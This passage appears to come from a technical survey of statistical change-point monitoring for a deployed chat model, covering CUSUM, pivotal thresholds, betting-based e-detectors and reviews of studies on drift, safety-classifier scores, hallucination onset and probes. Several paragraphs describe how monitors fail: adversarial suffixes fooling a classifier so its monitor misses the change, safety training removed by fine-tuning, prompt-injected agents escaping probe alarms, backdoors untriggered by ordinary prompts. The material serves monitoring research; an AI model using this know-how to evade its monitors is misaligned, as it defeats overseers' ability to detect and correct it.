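Zhang and colleagues simulated data in which each observation was a normal distribution whose mean depended on the last two, four or seven random shocks, with more shared shocks making the dependence stronger. They compared their monitor with one by Kutta and Kokoszka, applied to the same similarities, and with three that Boniece, Horváth and Trapani designed for independent data in *Sequential monitoring for distributional changepoints using degenerate U-statistics* (2025). The table shows false-alarm rates for a target of 5%, a baseline of 300 observations and 1,200 further observations. The ranges cover four versions of the data.

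| Shocks per observation | Zhang and colleagues | Kutta and Kokoszka | Three monitors for independent data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.4–4.6% | 7.2–7.8% | 21–36% |
| 4 | 5.1–5.5% | 10.4–10.9% | 58–87% |
| 7 | 5.0–6.6% | 15.4–16.8% | 87–99.6% |

Kutta and Kokoszka's monitor needs an estimate of the long-run covariance. When Zhang and colleagues gave it a nearly exact estimate, its rate fell to between 4.4% and 6.3%, so estimation error caused most of the excess. A baseline of 500 lowered the monitor's worst rate only to 13.5% and did not help the monitors for independent data.

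To compare power, they gave Kutta and Kokoszka's monitor the nearly exact covariance and adjusted both monitors to the same false-alarm rate. The new monitor was usually better at detecting late changes. Kutta and Kokoszka's compares the baseline with all later data, so observations from before a late change dilute its signal. For earlier changes, the new monitor was better when the bracket in the formula was large, but substantially worse when the bracket was close to zero, as it is for small shifts in the average.

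The new monitor detected a real change in spread earlier than Kutta and Kokoszka's monitor did. Zhang and colleagues treated the daily returns of S&P 500 stocks in each month as one distribution, and these distributions widened sharply in early 2020. The new monitor raised an alarm in March 2020 with either a five-year or a seven-year baseline. Kutta and Kokoszka's raised one in May with the seven-year baseline and in September with the five-year baseline.

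#### Running it without a fixed end

For the chat model, monitoring for five times the baseline's length lasts only two days. The operator could collect a baseline of 75,000 requests, which would cover the following month, or use the open-ended version. That version divides the statistic by a function that grows with time, such as k/m, and its limit is also pivotal. As with R(k), a change of time variable maps the infinite monitoring period onto an interval of length one, so a finite simulation can supply the threshold. The detection theory covers changes that occur within a fixed multiple of the baseline's length, and the false-alarm rates above apply only to the fixed-end version.

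The operator has to compute the distance from each new request to every earlier one. At 10,000 requests a day, each new request needs about 300,000 distances after a month, or some 20 million multiplications for 64 features. This is feasible, but the amount of computation keeps growing and the operator has to store every vector.

### Thresholds from simulation and resampling

The operator can also set a threshold from the baseline without a limit theorem. One way is to fit a model to the baseline, such as a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance matrix, and simulate many unchanged streams from it. This works for any statistic and lets the operator target the ARL directly, but a wrong model gives a wrong threshold, as a normal model would for the heavy-tailed feature above.

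A permutation test, like the one for log probabilities, needs no model of the data. If requests are independent and nothing has changed, every order of the same requests is equally likely, so shuffling them controls the false-alarm probability of a single test at any sample size. But shuffling destroys any dependence between successive requests, and a low false-alarm probability requires many shuffles, at least 299,999 for a probability of 1/300,000.

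The *bootstrap* builds artificial streams by drawing baseline requests at random, with replacement. A block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive requests, which preserves short-term dependence but requires choosing a block length, much like a bandwidth. Neither version can produce values more extreme than those in the baseline. With the t distribution, an outlier large enough to trigger the variance CUSUM by itself occurs about once in 3,200 requests. About one baseline in five contains no such outlier, so bootstrap streams drawn from it would also have none, and the threshold would be too low.

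Dependence is still a problem when the threshold comes from resampling. In their simulations, Zhang and colleagues computed the threshold for Kutta and Kokoszka's monitor from 500 bootstrap samples. These samples relied on an estimate of the long-run covariance, so they reproduced the errors in that estimate.

If successive requests to the chat model are nearly independent, simulation or the bootstrap is more practical, because it can target an ARL of 300,000 without adding randomness like that of V. Self-normalization becomes attractive when requests are strongly dependent and the operator can accept longer delays.

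### What "asymptotic" requires of the baseline

A pivotal limit is *asymptotic*, which means that the false-alarm probability approaches its target as the baseline grows. The theorem gives no bound on the error for a particular baseline. (E-detectors, which test for a change by betting against the no-change hypothesis, do not rely on such a limit.)

The baseline has to be long compared with the range over which values are correlated. When neighboring values have a correlation of 0.7, 100 values determine the mean only as precisely as 18 independent ones, and 400 values only as precisely as 71. This helps explain why the false-alarm rate for R(k) was still 7.8% with a baseline of 400.

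The approximation is also worse for rare false alarms than for common ones. Suppose an operator averages 100 squared standard normal values and sets an upper limit from the normal curve. A limit meant to give a 5% false alarm rate actually gives 5.7%, but one meant to give a rate of one in 300,000 gives about one in 16,000. Simulations at the 5% level are therefore little evidence of whether a pivotal threshold is accurate for much rarer false alarms.

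Monitoring more features requires a longer baseline. The vector version of R(k) multiplies by the inverse of an estimated covariance matrix, so it has the same estimation error as whitening. For independent normal requests and 64 features, this error inflates the squared statistic by a factor of about 2.9 on average with a baseline of 100, but by only 1.3% with a baseline of 5,000. With 3,584 raw activation coordinates, the factor is 3.5 even with a baseline of 5,000, so false alarms would be almost certain.

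Wang, Volgushev and Shao (2019), in *Inference for Change Points in High Dimensional Data*, note that earlier self-normalized tests for vectors cannot run when there are at least as many features as observations, and often work poorly even with somewhat fewer features. Their test uses products of different observations, so the only unknown scale is a single number, the Frobenius norm of the covariance matrix. Dividing the test statistic by the same statistic calculated on parts of the record cancels this norm. The test applies to finished records of independent observations, and they extend it to changes in covariance.

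The limit behind the published threshold assumes that the number of features grows and that no small set of directions dominates the variation. More precisely, tr(Σ⁴)/(tr Σ²)² must approach zero, where Σ is the covariance matrix. For 64 independent features with equal variances, this ratio is 0.016. If every pair of those features instead has a correlation of 0.3, the ratio is 0.86. The chat model's operator would therefore have to check the ratio before trusting the threshold.

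A longer baseline improves all these approximations, but it also makes the monitor respond to smaller changes. After long monitoring, R(k) with b = 0 raises an alarm whenever the averages differ by more than about 2.24/√m standard deviations. This is 0.032 for 5,000 baseline requests and 0.0032 for 500,000, and hardly any operator would care about a change of 0.0032 standard deviations. *Practically Significant Change Points in High Dimension* (Quanz and Dette, 2025) argues that, with many features, it is rarely plausible that every average stays exactly the same. It instead tests whether a change exceeds a size chosen in advance, using a self-normalized statistic designed for this. The test is for finished records, but the chat model's operator could use it after an alarm to decide whether the change is large enough to matter.

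## Setting the threshold by betting against the no-change hypothesis

A pivotal threshold becomes accurate only as the baseline grows. A betting argument can give a threshold that holds for any amount of data, if the bets are fairly priced. Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) describe the game in *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*. Before each observation, a bettor can buy tickets that cost 1 each. A ticket's payoff depends on the observation, can't be negative, and must average at most 1 if nothing has changed. The bettor starts with one unit of money and bets their whole fortune in every round. As long as nothing changes, no strategy makes money on average, so a large fortune is evidence of a change.

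If the bettor knows the densities before and after the change, the payoff that makes the money grow fastest is their likelihood ratio. Page's CUSUM already uses this payoff. Other payoffs work without either density, because a bet is fair as long as its average payoff under the no-change hypothesis is no more than the stake.

### A bet on spread

To bet on a rise in spread, the chat model's operator can use the squared distance from the baseline mean, which averages 64 for 64 standardized features. Let u be the squared distance divided by 64, with any value above 2 replaced by 2. The ticket pays

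L = 1 + λ(u − 1),

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money at stake. With no change, u averages at most 1, and so does L. This holds for any distribution with that average squared distance, including heavy-tailed and correlated ones. Because of the cap, a single outlier can at most double the money. The cap also allows bets on a fall in spread, with λ between −1 and 0, although the price must then allow for the small amount that the cap takes off the average.

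### From one bet to an e-detector

If a single bet starts with one unit of money, the amount of money over time is an *e-process*. This is a non-negative process whose expected value, if nothing has changed, is at most 1 at any stopping time, which is any rule for stopping that uses only the data so far. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the e-process ever reaches 1/α is then at most α, so raising an alarm when it reaches 20 limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%.

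A single bet is a poor monitor for late changes because the bettor keeps losing money until the change occurs. With λ = 1 and independent normal features, the logarithm of the bettor's money falls by about 157 in a day without a change. If every variance then rose by 5%, the bettor would need about 4,700 requests to recover that loss.

Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve this by starting a new bet, with a new unit of money, at every request. As with likelihood ratios, the Shiryaev–Roberts version adds up all the bets and the CUSUM version takes the largest. Neither has to track the bets separately:

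Mₙ = Lₙ × (Mₙ₋₁ + 1) for Shiryaev–Roberts,

Cₙ = Lₙ × max(Cₙ₋₁, 1) for CUSUM,

with M₀ = C₀ = 0. Here are both on six invented requests, with λ = 1:

| Request | Squared distance | Payoff L | Shiryaev–Roberts | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 64 | 1 | 1.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 80 | 1.25 | 3.44 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 96 | 1.5 | 6.66 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 160 | 2 (capped) | 15.31 | 3.75 |
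| 6 | 80 | 1.25 | 20.39 | 4.69 |

After the third request, the three bets are worth 0.94, 1.25 and 1.25, which add up to 3.44.

Both versions are *e-detectors*, which are non-negative processes with a bound on their expected value. When nothing has changed, the expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected stopping time. Shiryaev–Roberts satisfies this because, in its recursion, L averages at most 1 given the past, so M rises by at most 1 per request on average. CUSUM is never larger than Shiryaev–Roberts, so it is an e-detector too.

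The ARL guarantee takes only a few more lines. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm at request N, when M first reaches 1/α. Stop at N or after n requests, whichever comes first. M is at least 1/α if the alarm has occurred and is never negative, so

(1/α) × P(N ≤ n) ≤ E[M when we stop] ≤ E[min(N, n)].

As n grows, the right side approaches the ARL. If an alarm is certain to come eventually, the left side approaches 1/α, so the ARL is at least 1/α. If an alarm might never come, the ARL is infinite. For the chat model, the threshold is 300,000.

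The same inequality shows that P(N ≤ n) is at most nα, so the chat model's chance of a false alarm is at most 3.3% on the first day and 23% in the first week. An ARL of 300,000 does not guarantee these limits by itself. For example, a monitor that raises an alarm at the first request with probability one half, and otherwise waits until request 600,000, also has an ARL of 300,000. Ramdas (2026) proves in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that e-detectors limit the chance of a false alarm before any deadline, even one that depends on the data. Conversely, every alarm rule with this property is equivalent to some e-detector with a threshold.

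Shin and colleagues recommend Shiryaev–Roberts when the threshold is 1/α, because it never raises an alarm later than CUSUM does. In the extreme case where every ticket pays 1, M equals n and reaches the threshold when n reaches 1/α, while C stays at 1 and never reaches it.

### How much to stake

After a 5% rise in every variance, the logarithm of a bettor's money grows by about 0.033 per request with λ = 1. The money takes about 381 requests to grow from 1 to 300,000, compared with 315 requests for the CUSUM on squared distance, which assumed normal data. Ram and Ramdas (2026), in *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means*, prove a lower bound on the delay when the operator assumes only that a variable is bounded and that its average does not exceed a known limit. The best bet, which is λ = 1 for this change, attains this bound as the ARL grows.

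The right stake depends on how noisy the squared distance is. At an effective rank of 8, a bettor with λ = 1 would lose money even after the 5% rise. Since an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector, the operator can run five e-detectors with different stakes and average them. Averaging adds at most log 5 to the log threshold, which lengthens the delay by about 13%.

### An unknown price

Setting a fair price requires knowing the average payoff before the change. A baseline of 5,000 requests estimates the average of u with a standard error of 0.0025. Any error in this estimate affects every bet, so if the price is just one standard error too low, the ARL falls from 300,000 to about 100,000 requests, or ten days of traffic. Setting the price two standard errors above the estimate preserves the guarantee for about 98% of baselines and lengthens the delay from 381 requests to about 450.

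*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (Saha and Ramdas, 2026) avoids estimating the no-change average. It runs a Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector for every possible no-change average and raises an alarm only when all of the detectors exceed the threshold. One of the detectors uses the correct average, so the ARL guarantee is exact for any amount of data. The paper also gives a version for a change in the mean or variance of a normally distributed feature. The drawback is computation, because the exact method updates a bet for every past starting time, which after a month means 300,000 bets for each candidate average.

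### Betting on ranks

Bets on ranks can also be exactly fair. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) give each observation a score and calculate its *conformal p-value*, the share of scores so far that are lower, with ties broken at random. If the observations are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely, these p-values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A payoff of 1 + ε(p − 0.5) then averages exactly 1, whatever the distribution of the data. The resulting wealth is called a *conformal test martingale*.

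Their betting strategy, the Simple Jumper, divides the money among three accounts. One bets on high p-values (ε = 1), one on low p-values (ε = −1), and one does not bet. At each step, the strategy pools 1% of the money and redistributes it equally, so no account stays empty for long. To bet on a change in spread, the chat model's operator can use the squared distance from the baseline mean as the score. At an ARL of 300,000, the CUSUM version would need roughly 500 requests to detect a 5% rise in every variance after several days of unchanged traffic.

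The detection delay depends heavily on the choice of score. Vovk and colleagues tested their method on white wines followed by red ones. With Shiryaev–Roberts and a threshold of one million, the median delay was 27 wines when the score was the distance to the nearest wine in the training data, 64 when it was the signed error of a random forest's quality prediction, and 203 when it was the absolute error. In some runs the wealth eventually stopped growing, because the red wines had become a large part of the record and their scores no longer ranked as unusual.

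Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, prove that standard conformal detectors can have delays on the order of √ARL rather than log(ARL). One reason is that when a detector spreads its money over several strategies, the one that would profit from the change may have lost almost all its share before the change happens. They fix this by restarting the whole mixture at every request. With a score learned from the data, the delay then approaches the best possible rate, log(ARL) divided by the KL divergence, even though the distributions before and after the change are unknown.

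### Learning what to bet on

All these bets require choosing a score in advance. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the bettor revise its guess about the change as data arrive. They estimate the price from a calibration set, a separate sample from before the change. For each new observation, the monitor does the following:

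1. Use the earlier stream to choose a *witness function*, with values between 0 and 1, that should be higher after the change.
2. Evaluate it on the new observation and subtract its average over the calibration set.
3. Multiply this difference by λ = 0.5 and add 1 to obtain the payoff, then update the Shiryaev–Roberts sum.

They prove that for a fixed threshold of 1/α, the ARL is at least 1/α in the limit of a large calibration set. The proof requires independent observations and a witness function chosen without looking at the calibration set. The set of possible witness functions must also be simple enough for their averages to converge together. The theorem gives no minimum size for the calibration set.

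#### Calibration sets of 30

In simulations, Zhou and colleagues found that 30 calibration observations were enough to keep the ARL above targets of up to 10,000. But this ARL is averaged over calibration sets, so sets with very long waits can dominate it, as with any estimated threshold. In one simulation with a fixed witness function whose values had a standard deviation of 0.22, about 38% of calibration sets of 30 values gave a price low enough for the money to grow even though nothing had changed.

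At a threshold of 300, the distribution of false-alarm times was close to that of a monitor with the exact price, because the pricing error had little time to accumulate in the money. The error matters much more at the chat model's threshold of 300,000. With 30 calibration requests and a price one standard error too low, the bet on squared distance would raise a false alarm after about 760 requests.

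#### Reviews, birds and clinical notes

Zhou and colleagues compared several bettors. The embedding bettor splits the past stream where the average embeddings on the two sides differ most, then fits a logistic regression to distinguish them. The concept bettor has GPT-4.1-mini propose yes-or-no questions, such as whether a review mentions the restaurant's atmosphere, and looks for answers whose frequency has changed. An ensemble averages the e-detectors from these two bettors. For comparison, they also ran conformal monitors with fixed scores. The table omits a monitor that knew the true direction of the change.

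| Stream | Change | Two fastest monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews | Mentions of ambiance rise from 52% to 88% | Concept, ensemble |
| Bird photographs | Yellow bills rise from 17% to 64% | Ensemble, concept |
| Bird photographs | White crowns rise from 30% to 95% | Ensemble, concept |
| Clinical notes | A vendor updates the model that drafts them | Ensemble, embedding |

The clinical notes came from rheumatologists at the University of California, San Francisco, and each observation consisted of a clinician's edits to an AI-written draft. On these notes, every adaptive bettor detected the change substantially faster than the fixed monitors. The concept bettor was slower than the embedding bettor, but its questions helped explain the change. Concepts about unneeded content applied to 79% of notes before the update and 60% after it, consistent with what the clinicians reported.

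These experiments used only 50 or 100 observations before the change and 150 or 300 after it. Zhou and colleagues measured false alarms on unchanged reviews and photographs, but not on unchanged notes. They did not measure false alarms for the concept bettor, but argue that its design gives the same control. The concept bettor is also expensive. It cost $2.26 for a stream of 350 reviews and $13.59 for 250 notes. At those rates, it would cost between $65 and $540 a day for the chat model.

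### Can the embedding bettor detect a change in spread?

In general, the embedding bettor cannot detect a change in spread that leaves the mean embedding unchanged. It searches for a split by comparing only averages, so the split it finds is arbitrary. The logistic regression then scores each request with a weighted sum of the embedding's coordinates. If both sides of the split have the same average in every coordinate, the best weights are all zero and the witness function is constant. With limited data, the fitted weights reflect random noise, so the bets have no consistent advantage.

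Embeddings of a fixed length are a partial exception. If every embedding has length 1, the squared length of the mean plus the total variance equals 1. A rise in total variance from 0.80 to 0.84 therefore reduces the length of the mean from 0.45 to 0.40, which the bettor can detect. A change in correlations can still leave the mean unchanged.

The operator can fix this by giving each embedding an extra coordinate equal to its squared distance from the baseline mean. A rise in total variance then raises the average of that coordinate. The baseline mean must come from requests outside the calibration set, because the theorem requires the witness function to be independent of that set. To detect new correlations, the operator would also need to add products of pairs of coordinates. All the changes that Zhou and colleagues made themselves altered how often something appeared, so their experiments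 do not test the bettor on a change in spread alone.

### Comparing a model with its certified version

If an earlier version of the model is still available, the operator can run it alongside the current one and needs no estimated price. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, designed such a test for a regulator who has certified a model, or a developer who keeps fine-tuning one. They send each prompt to both versions and score both answers for some behavior, such as toxicity. If b is the certified version's score and b′ the current one's, the payoff is

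(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε),

where φ is a small neural network trained on earlier scores, with outputs between −½ and ½. If the behavior is the same, φ(b) and φ(b′) have the same average and cancel. An update to the grader affects both scores, so the test would not mistake it for a change in the model. Because φ can be nonlinear, it can also respond to a change in the spread of the scores.

The auditor tolerates a change of up to ε. Richter and colleagues measure change by the largest average difference φ(b) − φ(b′) that any permitted network can produce. If this difference is at most ε, the numerator averages at most 1 + ε, which is no more than exp(ε), so the bet is still fair or unfavorable. The auditor can choose ε by measuring the change between two acceptable versions, such as the same model with different sampling settings.

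Richter and colleagues used fine-tuning to remove the safety training from versions of Llama 3, Gemma and Mistral, then tested them with ε = 0 and a 5% limit on false alarms. For Llama 3, the test detected even the least altered versions in almost 80% of runs within 2,000 prompts. False alarms stayed below 5% for all three models. In a translation audit, they set ε to about 0.0072, the difference that a change of prompting style makes. The test distinguished Llama 3 from the stronger translator Aya-23-8B in nearly every run after 100 prompts. Richter and colleagues warn that the test is not designed to find backdoors, which ordinary prompts may never trigger.

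The audit uses a single e-process, so it suits a check that begins after a known update. In continuous monitoring, the bet loses money while the model is unchanged, and the tolerance ε increases that loss. With ε = 0.0038, the value Richter and colleagues used for differences in sampling settings, the logarithm of the money falls by at least 38 on average over 10,000 prompts to an unchanged model. Starting a new bet with each batch of prompts would turn the audit into an e-detector and avoid this accumulated loss.

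### Betting compared with pivotal thresholds

Bets can also limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, so they can be compared directly with the pivotal statistic R(k). The operator divides one unit of money among all possible starting times, instead of adding a new unit at every request, and raises an alarm when the total reaches 20. The next table compares the two methods for a 5% rise in every variance, using squared distance, a baseline of 5,000 and a 5% limit on false alarms. The share for a bet that starts at request k falls slightly faster than 1/k, and the price includes the margin of two standard errors.

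| Method | Change at the start | Change after a month |
|---|---|---|
| R(k) with its pivotal threshold | 630 requests | 38,400 requests |
| Bet on squared distance | 125 requests | 760 requests |

Much of the difference after a month comes from the unchanged requests in R(k)'s average. The bet's guarantee is also slightly weaker because it fails for the 2% of baselines whose margin is too small.

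In *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of language models that grade other models' answers, an e-process raised false alarms on at most 3% of unchanged streams in each of two datasets. A rolling z-test, which repeats an ordinary test on recent data, raised them on 75% and 67%. After calibration, Page–Hinkley, a relative of CUSUM, raised false alarms on only 8% and 3%, but it detected a slight increase in the grader's leniency in only 8% and 40% of runs, compared with 97% and 83% for the e-process.

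Pivotal thresholds work better than bets when requests depend on one another, because the long-run variance or self-normalization can account for short-range dependence. A bet is fair only if the ticket's average payoff, given all earlier requests, is at most its price. If unusual requests come in clusters, the average payoff is higher after each one, so a price based on the overall average is too low. Conformal p-values have the same weakness, since clustered requests are not exchangeable. Bets are therefore better for streams of nearly independent requests, especially when a change may come long after monitoring starts.

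## What happened when these tests were run on language models

Researchers tried sequential tests on neural networks before chat models were common. Ackerman, Dube and Farchi (2020), in *Sequential drift detection in deep learning classifiers*, monitored an image classifier while images of a new kind, such as plants instead of animals, gradually entered its input. For each batch of images, they averaged the activations in the layer before the output and measured the distance from this average to the average for the training images. They tested the sequence of distances with Ross's change-point software, which holds the chance of a false alarm constant at each step.

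Averaging each batch suits detecting a shift in the mean but discards most of the evidence about spread. With an ordinary squared distance, the average of 100 images provides only about as much information about the total variance as a single image does.

The tests on language models are more recent. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) monitored the scores that safety classifiers give to prompts. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) tried to detect where a hallucination begins in an answer, and *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) looked for signs that a model is losing track of a long conversation. Two other studies used activations. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) set alarm thresholds for probes, and *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) monitored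 distances between activations. None of the five tested a change in spread while the average stayed the same, and neither did Zhou and colleagues with their bets on embeddings or Chauvin and colleagues with their checks for changed models behind APIs.

| Study | Data | Change | Detector | Target for false alarms | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leong | Safety scores of prompts | From harmless to mostly harmful prompts | Comparison of a recent window with a fixed sample | 3% of short streams | About 40 prompts |
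| Itkin | 33 features per token | Start of a hallucination | CUSUM with a learned score | ARL of 100 tokens | 11 to 13 tokens for the onsets caught |
| Şenol | Quality scores per turn | Loss of accuracy, harder questions | Five detectors, including CUSUM | 5% of 100-turn dialogues | Few detections within 33 turns |
| Gao | Probe scores | None, since each case is judged separately | Fixed threshold | 5% or 10% of cases | Not applicable |
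| Saeed and colleagues | Distances between activations | New subjects, labels or options | CUSUM | 5% of streams | About 12 items for new subjects |

### Scores from safety classifiers

Leong used four classifiers that score prompts for harmfulness: two small ones based on the text model DeBERTa, and two large language models, Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma. Each stream began with 500 harmless prompts, followed by 300 prompts of one of five kinds: paraphrases of harmful prompts, harmful prompts in Singlish, known jailbreaks, harmful prompts with adversarial suffixes, or long texts containing a harmful passage. Leong ran each classifier on each kind of stream with 20 random seeds and two window lengths, for a total of 800 runs.

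The monitor compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each sample at or below that score. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. The threshold is the 97th percentile of the highest values that this statistic reached in 50 unchanged streams.

All 800 runs produced an alarm, but Leong counts only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the other 106, the monitor raised an alarm before the change or on a parallel stream that never changed. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with the shorter window and 45.6 with the longer one.

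As Leong points out, these changes are easy to detect because the stream switches abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones, and the classifiers are designed to measure that difference. If the old and new scores do not overlap, the KS statistic equals the share of new prompts in the window. In a related experiment with a DeBERTa classifier, the threshold was 0.292, so an alarm would come after about 30 new prompts in a window of 100. That classifier's average delays were between 23.5 and 36.5 prompts, about as short as this monitor allows. The long texts tested little harmful content because the software cut every text off after 1,000 characters, which left only harmless filler in 200 of the 300. The runs did not measure accuracy, so an alarm did not show that a classifier had become less accurate.

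Weaker changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation where harmful prompts made up a constant share of the traffic, the KS monitor needed a share of 20% to detect at least 80% of the changes. CUSUM needed only 4%, with a delay of about 930 prompts. At a share of 12%, CUSUM took 88 prompts, whereas the KS monitor took 1,421 and detected only 55% of the changes. The KS monitor uses only the data in its current window, while CUSUM accumulates evidence over time.

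An attacker can also evade a monitor by fooling the classifier that supplies its scores. Leong tested 22 harmful prompts with suffixes optimized to make DeBERTa score them as safe. DeBERTa gave most of them scores similar to those of harmless prompts, and a monitor using its scores missed the change in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard's scores for the same prompts rose, and a monitor using those scores detected the change in 14 of 40 runs.

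The KS statistic responds only weakly to changes in spread. If the variance of a normally distributed score doubles, the largest difference between the old and new cumulative distributions is 0.083. With a threshold of 0.292, the monitor would rarely detect this change, whereas a variance CUSUM needs about 82 requests to detect it.

The monitor raised a false alarm in 2.0% to 9.5% of unchanged 500-prompt streams, depending on the classifier. It could not raise an alarm during the first 200 or 400 prompts, so these rates correspond very roughly to one false alarm per 2,000 to 10,000 prompts. The chat model's operator would get one to five false alarms a day. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, the rate for one classifier rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalculating the threshold on mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%.

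### The first hallucinated token

Itkin monitored individual answers from RAGTruth, a dataset in which people have marked the hallucinated passages. The test set contains 2,700 answers, of which 943 include a hallucination. The change point is the first hallucinated token. The monitor uses 33 numbers per token: text statistics, token log probabilities, and scores from a model that checks whether one text follows from another. It doesn't use internal activations of the model that wrote the answer.

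A small neural network that carries information forward from token to token estimates the probability that each token is hallucinated. The monitor converts this probability to log-odds and subtracts the midpoint between the average log-odds for hallucinated tokens and the average for other tokens. It then adds the result to an ordinary CUSUM.

For an ARL of 100 tokens, Lorden's lower bound on the delay is approximately log(100)/D, where D is the KL divergence between the features of hallucinated tokens and those of other tokens. Itkin estimated D at 3.5, which gives a bound of about 1.3 tokens. The actual delays were much longer:

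| Detector | Average delay for onsets caught | Share of onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on each token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Gradient-boosted trees on each token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network with a fixed threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The delays in the table exclude missed onsets, which favors detectors that catch only the easiest ones. If each miss counts as a delay until the end of the answer, the average delay is between 56 and 66 tokens. Even a delay of 11.5 tokens is late, because the average hallucinated passage lasts only about 11 tokens. False alarms would also make the monitor unusable for the chat model. Answers in the data average about 120 tokens, so an ARL of 100 means roughly one false alarm per answer.

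Itkin traces most of the gap between delays of 1.3 and 11.5 tokens to the network's score, which captures only 0.78 out of a KL divergence of 3.5. That alone would lengthen the delay to 5.9 tokens. The remaining factor of two arises because the formula assumes independent increments, but neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.94. Rescaling the score cannot shorten the delay, because the threshold would have to change in the same proportion.

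*Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) applies a simpler CUSUM to the user's prompt. It looks for a lasting rise in the entropy of the model's predictions, which measures its uncertainty about each token, after an adversarial suffix begins. The method tests only for a rise in the mean, and its main experiments use a threshold chosen to classify whole prompts well rather than to fix an ARL. They also subtract no allowance from the standardized entropy at each step, so the sum does not tend to return to zero on normal text. For independent tokens, the ARL then grows with the square of the threshold instead of exponentially, and long prompts are much more likely to cause false alarms than short ones.

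### Quality scores in long conversations

In Şenol's main experiment, a user reports events such as deliveries to a warehouse over 100 turns and asks about the current state each time. A program calculates the correct answers. GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B each had 30 of these dialogues. They answered about 60% of the questions correctly at the start but only about 10% after 20 turns, even when the questions did not become harder.

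Şenol scored the replies for accuracy and for qualities that can be judged without knowing the correct answer, such as logical coherence. Five detectors then monitored the average of the latest 20 scores: CUSUM, the related Page–Hinkley test, EWMA (an exponentially weighted moving average), DDM and ADWIN. DDM compares the error rate with its lowest level so far, and ADWIN compares the older and newer parts of a window whose length it adjusts. All five are designed to detect a change in an average.

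No detector gave a reliable early warning. Accuracy began to fall at the first turn, so there was no normal period to use as a baseline. Accuracy collapsed in the same way in the dialogues meant to represent normal behavior, and for most settings no threshold on accuracy kept false alarms to 5%. Detectors that monitored the other scores caught at most 11% of the planned changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

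Şenol also gave the models a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation history, which prevented the collapse. Another test checked whether the detectors could find the planned changes in difficulty. CUSUM on accuracy found them in 6 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3 and 1 of 18 with Gemma, partly because the monitor could not raise an alarm before turn 40 and some changes came at turn 34. A later version without this restriction detected changes in 14 of 18 dialogues with Llama-3, but it raised alarms in 3 of 12 dialogues without a change. ADWIN never raised an alarm because of a coding error, but correcting the error did not change the conclusions.

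A single conversation also contains too little data. Şenol calculates that one test on the average of 20 independent answers, with a 5% false-alarm probability, has an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 0.80 only if the fall is at least 0.24. Repeated testing makes detection harder. In simulations of the actual detectors, a single conversation was enough only for falls of about 0.5. Pooling the answers from six conversations at each turn reduced the detectable fall to 0.2, and pooling 18 reduced it to 0.1. An operator with thousands of conversations a day should therefore monitor them together.

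One of the scores measures spread by how similar several replies to the same prompt are. For GPT-4o-mini, this similarity rose from 0.94 to 0.98 while accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08. A monitor that tested only for a fall in similarity would miss this decline, and one that tested for changes in either direction would not show whether the replies had become better or worse.

### From a good probe to a usable alarm

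Gao tested how well probes work when an operator has to choose a threshold in advance. On two of the tasks, recognizing high-stakes requests and predicting refusals, monitors that combined a probe with features of the text had AUCs of 0.957 and 0.935. With thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 5%, they detected only 64% and 72% of the relevant cases. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including those with far too many false alarms, while the operator needs relevant cases to score higher than nearly all normal ones.

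Part of the shortfall came from cautious thresholds. Gao set them high enough to be 95% confident of keeping false alarms within the 5% limit, and the actual rates were only 0.7% and 2.4%. This level of confidence requires at least 59 independent normal cases, because if 5% of normal cases exceed a threshold, the chance that all 59 fall below it is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. A test with web-browsing agents had only 23 such cases, so no threshold met the requirement. For a limit of one in 300,000, the same rule would require about 900,000 normal requests, or three months of the chat model's traffic.

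The results were worse for agents exposed to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent retrieves. The probes used Qwen2.5-7B's activations from just after the agent received such text to predict whether it would carry out the instructions. Gao ran each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any safe attempt exceeded the threshold, so the threshold had to be much higher than for a single attempt. One probe had an AUC of 0.922 on single attempts, but at the 5% false-alarm threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. Another probe's threshold was meant to allow 10% false alarms, but the actual rate was 18.7%, or 20.0% when the probe was combined with text features. Gao attributes this to differences between the calibration and test cases.

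These monitors judge each case separately, so they are not change-point tests. A running sum combines many scores, so it can use a weaker probe. Suppose a probe's scores are normally distributed and problem requests score two standard deviations higher than others on average, which gives an AUC of 0.92. If an update turns 5% of the chat model's requests into problem requests, the average score rises by only 0.1 standard deviations, and a mean CUSUM takes about 2,520 requests to detect the change.

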